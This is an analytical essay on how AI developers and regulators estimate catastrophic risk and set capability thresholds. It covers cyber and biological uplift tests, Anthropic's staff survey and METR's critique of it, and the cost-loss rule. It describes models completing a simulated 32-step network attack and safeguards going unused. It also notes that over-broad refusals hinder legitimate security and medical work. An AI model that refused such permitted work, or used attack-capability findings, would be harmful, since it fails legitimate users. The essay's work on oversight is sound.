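Waiting to see whether the harm occurs is too slow a way to test the extinction estimates, as it was for the outbreak estimates. Suppose an official thinks the worried group's estimate of 20 per cent and the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent are equally likely to be right, and the risk is spread evenly from 2023 to 2100. If the harm has not occurred by 2030, the official should lower the probability that the worried group is right only from 50 to 49.5 per cent.

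Ordinary accuracy scores do not help either. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. In a year without an epidemic, a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.005 per cent scores even closer to zero. Both scores are almost perfect, although the forecasts would lead the outbreak agency to opposite decisions. For the same reason, a forecaster who always predicts that nothing will change will have an excellent record until the first catastrophe. This partly explains why that rule did so well in the tournament, where many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

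Short-run accuracy is more useful for the steps that lead to a harm, as test questions were for the outbreak agency. For AI, those steps include what models can do and how much they help novices. An agency can also correct for a panel's known bias, for example by planning for AI to pass a test earlier than the panel expects.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, argues that a single probability is often the wrong way to describe AI risks, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star and two are blank, but you have not seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. CSET recommends reporting both the minimum, which it calls belief, and the maximum, which it calls plausibility. If the decision threshold is below 1 in 6 or above 4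 in 6, the unseen sides do not affect the decision. If it is in between, the decision-maker has to look at more sides or use a rule that works with a range of probabilities.

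## Setting thresholds for AI systems and judging when a model crosses them

AI developers cannot wait for forecasters to agree, because they have to decide whether to release each new model and with what safeguards. They could base that decision on a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm they will accept. For example, a company might refuse to raise the chance of a successful biological attack by more than 0.01 percentage points. In practice, the leading developers rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A company might add safeguards once a model can give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon.

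### Using risk estimates to place capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares AI with industries that already put numbers on acceptable risk. Under US aviation guidance, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and operators whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

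A risk threshold concerns the harm itself, so a company can use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons and spend its safety budget consistently. A company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may accept far more danger from one ability than from another. Committing to a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

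Koessler and colleagues do not think risk estimates are good enough to base release decisions on. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about possible attackers. A company that must stop when its estimate is above the limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend.

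They therefore propose that a company use risk estimates mainly to decide where its capability thresholds should be:

1. Define the risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which sets out the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and put the capability threshold there.

The company then tests each new model for the ability, which it can measure more reliably than the risk. Koessler and colleagues want the risk estimate to inform the capability threshold but not determine it, so a company with good reason to distrust the estimate can leave the threshold unchanged. They would also let risk estimates inform decisions about individual releases, for example by requiring the company to tell its board or a regulator when an estimate is too high.

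This only moves the unreliable estimate to an earlier stage. The biosecurity forecasters whose answers differed by a factor of 200 would presumably also disagree about which ability makes the risk unacceptable. One advantage is that the company makes the estimate before it has a particular model to sell, though it still gains from a low estimate because that justifies a looser capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people about different steps of an attack, since someone who sees only one step cannot easily manipulate the overall estimate.

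A company also can't simply copy a limit from elsewhere, because limits differ by industry and country. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### Who should set the thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts in autumn 2024 who should set thresholds and how. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. The experts rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

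| Statement | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Governments and companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Panels that also include researchers, civil society and affected people should set them | 1.08 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model is over a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
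| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| Risk thresholds should inform release decisions | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |

The last two rows reverse the order of priority that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Experts preferred consulting risk estimates at release to using them to set capability thresholds. They were much less sure about a strict rule forbidding the release of any model above a risk threshold. The average response to that rule was exactly zero, which could mean that experts were split or had no strong view.

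People who worked in the private sector were less supportive of outside control. They averaged 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They averaged −0.08 on whether capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. This could be because of self-interest, or because they know more about how poor the estimates are.

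The survey is better evidence on who should set thresholds than on whether to have them. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. Only 116 people finished the questionnaire. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal to combine risk and capability thresholds, so the survey is not an independent test of it.

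### What the companies' thresholds say

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the policies of three leading developers in July 2026. In outline, the thresholds were:

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | none | enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional harm | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets |
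| Biological weapons | lower: significant help to people with basic technical training. Upper: significant help to expert-backed teams in causing damage far beyond COVID-19 | enough help to people with low or medium resources to cause severe additional harm | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering itself |
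| AI research | AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past | a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Google DeepMind defines its cyberattack threshold by additional harm, while OpenAI defines its threshold by what the model can do, so a model could cross one but not the other. Anthropic discussed a cyber threshold in an earlier policy without settling on one, and dropped the category in February 2026.

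For example, evaluators had two models released that April attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its policy requires. Mythos Preview did better on this test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

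A loosely worded threshold may not settle whether a model has crossed it. Anterola and colleagues quote what Anthropic wrote about its upper biological threshold when it released Claude Opus 4.7. Taken "at face value", the wording would cover that model and many others, because they already give significant help to people working on new weapons. Anthropic called this a very literal reading that did not match the risks it was worried about, concluded that the model was below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold if the company decides what the threshold means after testing the model.

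### Expected harm as a common measure

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all developers would share, so that no company gains by adopting a weaker one. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack,

expected yearly harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, added up over all the kinds of attack. They then multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less for access limited to vetted users, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

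For the theft of passwords by deceptive emails, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, a success rate of 10 per cent and a loss of $10,000 per successful theft, or $80 billion a year. If AI raised the success rate to 12 per cent and changed nothing else, the annual loss would be $96 billion, of which $16 billion would be due to AI.

Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in additional harm across all kinds of attack. They use a reference level of $1 billion, taken from a California law on catastrophic AI risks. To reduce the harm to that level, a developer would have to limit attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what public release would give them.

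These results come mostly from the team's own assumptions, not from an expert panel. One exception is the total yearly cost of cybercrime, which is about $500 billion according to outside research. The team chose the figures for ten kinds of attack to add up to that total, and also chose the factors for different kinds of release. They would like to replace these assumptions with incident data, audits and experts' estimates from the IDEA protocol.

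They check whether the conclusion about public access depends on the most doubtful figures. The research gives a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion for the cost of cybercrime, and at the bottom of that interval the additional harm would still be nearly $14 billion. If AI helped defenders enough to cancel three-quarters of the extra harm from simple frauds, about $31 billion would remain.

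The comparison with $1 billion is weaker than these margins suggest. The law's figure is for damage from a single incident, whereas the calculation gives a yearly total, almost three-quarters of which comes from common frauds and simple malware. On the team's figures for password theft, AI would cause $1 billion of harm if it raised the success rate from 10 per cent to 10.125 per cent. The victims' losses would be real but not catastrophic, and a model that only writes persuasive emails might cause them. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure only as an order of magnitude.

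### A cyber threshold based on ten runs

Because of these weaknesses, the proposed trigger relies on a test of the model rather than on the dollar figures. A model would cross the lowest cyber threshold if it could complete the whole 32-step attack within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. Anterola and colleagues consider this workable because evaluators can repeat the test, and breach reports, records of software flaws and surveys of victims offer some check on the other parts of the calculation.

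To stop the result from depending on one lucky run, they state the rule in terms of a confidence interval: the model crosses the threshold if the lower end of the interval for its completion rate is above zero. But with the method they name, the Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower end is above zero whenever there has been at least one success. A single run can therefore still decide the matter, and the chance of a success depends on how many runs the evaluators do:

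| Model's true completion rate | Chance of crossing in 10 runs | Chance of crossing in 50 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 89 per cent | nearly 100 per cent |

For the same reason, failing all ten runs is weak evidence that a model has a low completion rate. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten, as having a completion rate below 5 per cent, but a model with a true rate of 26 per cent would also fail ten times in a row about one time in 20. Performance also kept improving as evaluators raised the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that is below the threshold in the test may be above it for an attacker with a larger budget. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number of runs and the budget in advance, which makes results comparable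 between companies but does not show that the chosen numbers are strict enough.

### Why the evidence on biology is too thin

For biological weapons, nobody has observed any of the three quantities in the formula. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that *N* is effectively zero, no one has recorded how often a full attempt succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Cybersecurity analysts can correct a bad estimate when new data arrive, but for biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that expert elicitation could make the estimates more careful but could not check them against real attacks.

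The tests also have gaps. A useful test would leave room for models to improve, be independently validated and cover every stage of an attack, but none was found that did all three. Anthropic's trials come closest, since they measure how much a model improves people's plans. Plans improved by a factor of 1.82 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 with Claude Opus 4.5, just under the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor. The samples were small and the results were given without uncertainty intervals, so the rise and the later fall may both be due to chance.

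Another difficulty is that AI helps much more with some stages than others. Language models are very good at summarising the scientific literature, but other stages depend on materials and hands-on skill. If an attacker needs to succeed at every stage, a large gain at one does little while the others remain very hard. This agrees with the laboratory trial in which language models gave novices no clear advantage. The argument is less reassuring where there are several ways to get through a stage. With two independent routes that each have a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 36 per cent. Anterola and colleagues also think that laboratory automation is reducing the practical barriers.

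One proposal describes how a biological threshold might work once the evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and analysts would combine the estimates in a simulation. A model would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results was above a set level, such as a doubling of the chance of success, and the gain came from the practical stages. No company could apply this rule today, because no panel has yet produced suitable estimates for those stages.

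### Triggers set on the mean or on the 95th percentile

Such a simulation would probably produce a wide range of results even with careful experts, because their disagreements about each step multiply. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the experts put the chance of success at each step between 0.1 and 0.3, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of completing all three is then between 0.001 and 0.027. With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of harm from each success, the expected annual harm is between $10 million and $270 million, a 27-fold range that results from a threefold disagreement on each step.

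A regulator who wants a single trigger has to choose a point in that range. Suppose every value from 0.1 to 0.3 is equally likely at each step, and developers must add safeguards if the overall chance of success is above 0.9 per cent.

| Relation between the steps | Mean | 95th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The errors in the three estimates are independent | 0.8 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| If one estimate is too low, the others are too low by the same amount | 1.0 per cent | 2.4 per cent |

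If the trigger is set on the 95th percentile, the developer adds safeguards whether or not the errors at different steps are related. If it is set on the mean, the decision depends on whether the errors are related, which they often are. For example, an expert who underestimates how fast attackers learn will probably do so at every step. An analyst who multiplies the three average estimates gets 0.8 per cent, but this calculation ignores any relationship between the errors.

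The mean is the right figure for comparing expected costs, as in the cost-loss rule. Using the 95th percentile is usually more cautious, because a regulator then acts whenever there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the true value is above the limit. But it can be less cautious than using the mean. Suppose 24 experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01 per cent and one puts it at 20 per cent. With equal weighting, the mean is 0.81 per cent, but the 95th percentile is only 0.01 per cent, because the dissenter has 4 per cent of the weight. The outbreak agency, with its limit of 0.5 per cent, would act if it used the mean but not if it used the percentile. An agency worried about rare catastrophes could require safeguards when either figure is above its limit.

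Anterola and colleagues propose two thresholds that treat doubt in opposite ways. A model counts as safe under the cyber threshold until a test shows that it can complete the attack, but a 10 per cent chance that it gives too much help would be enough to cross the biological threshold. The difference makes some sense, because evaluators who are unsure about a cyber result can run the test again, while nobody can test a full biological attack.

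### How fast AI research is moving

Automated AI research is a different kind of danger because it could speed up progress in every other ability before safeguards are ready. Its expected harm can't be estimated from precedent because there is none, so Anterola and colleagues look for the least strict threshold that fits all three companies' policies. They arrive at AI progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months, measured by an index that combines many tests of ability.

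On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is about 2.7 times the rate between two earlier Anthropic models (16.4 points a year) and well short of five times.

It is also above two, the multiple in Anthropic's own policy. Anterola and colleagues treat the two multiples as equivalent because doubling the pace for a year produces as much extra progress as multiplying it by five for three months. By that standard, Anthropic's models had gained about 10 of the 16.4 extra points needed. If "double the rate" instead means a rate measured over a few months, the models would already have met that part of the threshold. Whether automation was the cause would still be unsettled, because that cannot be determined from the index.

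A threshold of this kind is also crossed late by design. The jump to Mythos Preview happened before the model was available to help with research, so its effect on research will appear only in later scores. A minimum that every company can already accept will also be the last threshold reached.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 was close to automating research. The model had saturated most of the automated tests, scoring too high for them to measure the limits of its abilities. lifearchitect (2026), in *Special edition*, quotes Anthropic's statement that those tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the danger. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.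 Anthropic reported that none of them thought so, and concluded that the risk was very low.

METR, the organisation that tests AI models, examined this argument in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It found several faults in the survey:

- **The answers were too coarse.** The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".
- **The framing suggested an answer.** The survey told staff that it was a main input to ruling the higher risk level in or out. The table containing the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
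- **The follow-up went one way.** Five people first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them, and said afterwards that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
- **One answer was missing.** One of the five never directly said that the model was below the threshold. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a negative answer.
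- **The sample was small,** and people are poor judges of how AI affects their own work.

The first fault is the most damaging. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would all have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. The survey could show that staff thought the model probably could not replace a researcher, but not that they thought the chance was very low.

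The follow-up is a subtler problem because nobody asked the 11 people who chose the lowest answer whether they had misread the question too. Some of them may have, and correcting errors on only one side moves the result towards the other, even if every correction is right. In the Delphi and IDEA methods, everyone gets the chance to revise. Clearing up misreadings is still good practice, and METR saw no sign in the summaries it received that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

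Staff also differed widely on the easier question of how much the model had already raised productivity. Their estimates ran from 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent and a mean of 152 per cent, according to the passage that lifearchitect quotes. If they disagree this much about the help they are already getting, their forecasts of what the model could do with better tools should have wide ranges.

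METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research. Evidence from public use helps check a past judgement, but a developer does not have it before release. METR also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. A "no" to the survey's question would not rule that out.

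For future surveys, METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and either an answer option for chances below 1 per cent or a free choice of percentage. It expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing option, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. The review was limited because Anthropic chose what confidential material to share and could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing, but METR wants to end such vetoes.

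### What Anthropic has used since

Anthropic's policy now bases the threshold on the pace of AI progress rather than on whether AI could replace a researcher, and its report on Mythos Preview in April included the index scores described above. Its next risk report came out on 14 August 2026. According to a summary by Webull, an investment platform, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, so its models were still below the threshold. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

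The new question is better, since research can speed up long before AI replaces anyone. But answering it requires Anthropic to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. The saturation that led Anthropic to survey its staff in February also remains. Outside scrutiny would help. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the report, but thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so.

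### When a developer cannot rule an ability out

When tests can no longer settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can also treat it as if it had. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biological weapons, but applied the safeguards anyway. It later did the same for GPT-5.5, while presenting its tests as ruling out the higher Critical level. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower biological threshold, after its tests had failed to rule this out. The choice between precaution and staff judgement therefore does not neatly separate the two companies.

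Like the worst-case rules, this kind of precaution doesn't require anyone to agree on a probability. It also gives developers a reason to build better tests, because they must act unless they can rule the danger out. If they were allowed to wait for proof of danger, they could keep selling a model for as long as its tests were inconclusive.

"Cannot rule out" has no fixed meaning. Strictly, a developer can never rule anything out, and different people will stop worrying at a probability of 10 per cent, 1 per cent or one in a million. As more tests saturate, the phrase may come to apply to every new model. It would then no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, and developers and regulators would have to rely on the next threshold up.

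### False alarms and missed crossings

The cost-loss rule turns the phrase into a number. Here *C* is the cost of the safeguards and *L* is the harm they would prevent if the model has the dangerous ability. If *C* is $20 million and *L* is $1 billion, the developer should add the safeguards when the chance that the model has the ability is above *C*/*L*, which is 2 per cent.

| Chance at which the developer adds safeguards | How many times *C* the harm *L* would have to be for this to be right |
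| --- | --- |
| 50 per cent | 2 |
| 10 per cent | 10 |
| 2 per cent | 50 |
| 1 per cent | 100 |

Anthropic's survey could only separate chances above 50 per cent from those below. Fifty per cent would be the right dividing line only if a missed crossing did twice as much harm as the safeguards cost. An employee who put the chance at 3 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent would both have ticked "unlikely", although with the figures above either estimate would have given Anthropic a reason to act. METR wanted to add an answer for chances below 1 per cent, which would be the right dividing line if a missed crossing did 100 times as much harm as the safeguards cost.

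False alarms also do harm. A model that refuses advanced cyber requests also refuses some people trying to find and repair flaws, and strict biological filters can hinder medical research. These losses belong in *C*, along with the developer's lost sales. They are a good reason to limit safeguards to dangerous uses, or to give vetted users fuller access.

But a developer can correct one of these mistakes more easily than the other. It can relax unnecessary restrictions when better tests arrive, whereas it cannot get back copies of a dangerous model that people have downloaded. A low cut-off therefore makes most sense for downloadable models. A developer has more room to wait when the model stays on its own servers, provided that it would notice misuse in time.

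The developer is also poorly placed to choose the cut-off alone, because it bears much of *C* while most of *L* would fall on other people. A company that considered only its own share of each would wait too long, which supports the surveyed experts' view that companies should not set thresholds by themselves. A regulator could make "cannot rule out" a definite rule by requiring safeguards unless independent assessors put the chance below a published figure, such as 2 per cent. The assessors would still disagree, so the regulator would have to say in advance whether it will use their mean or highest estimate.

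Somebody also has to check that the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that the filters had been off for eleven months in those chats. Anthropic had been treating its models as above the lower biological threshold since May 2025, so the failure was in carrying out the response, and a more cautious threshold would not have prevented it.
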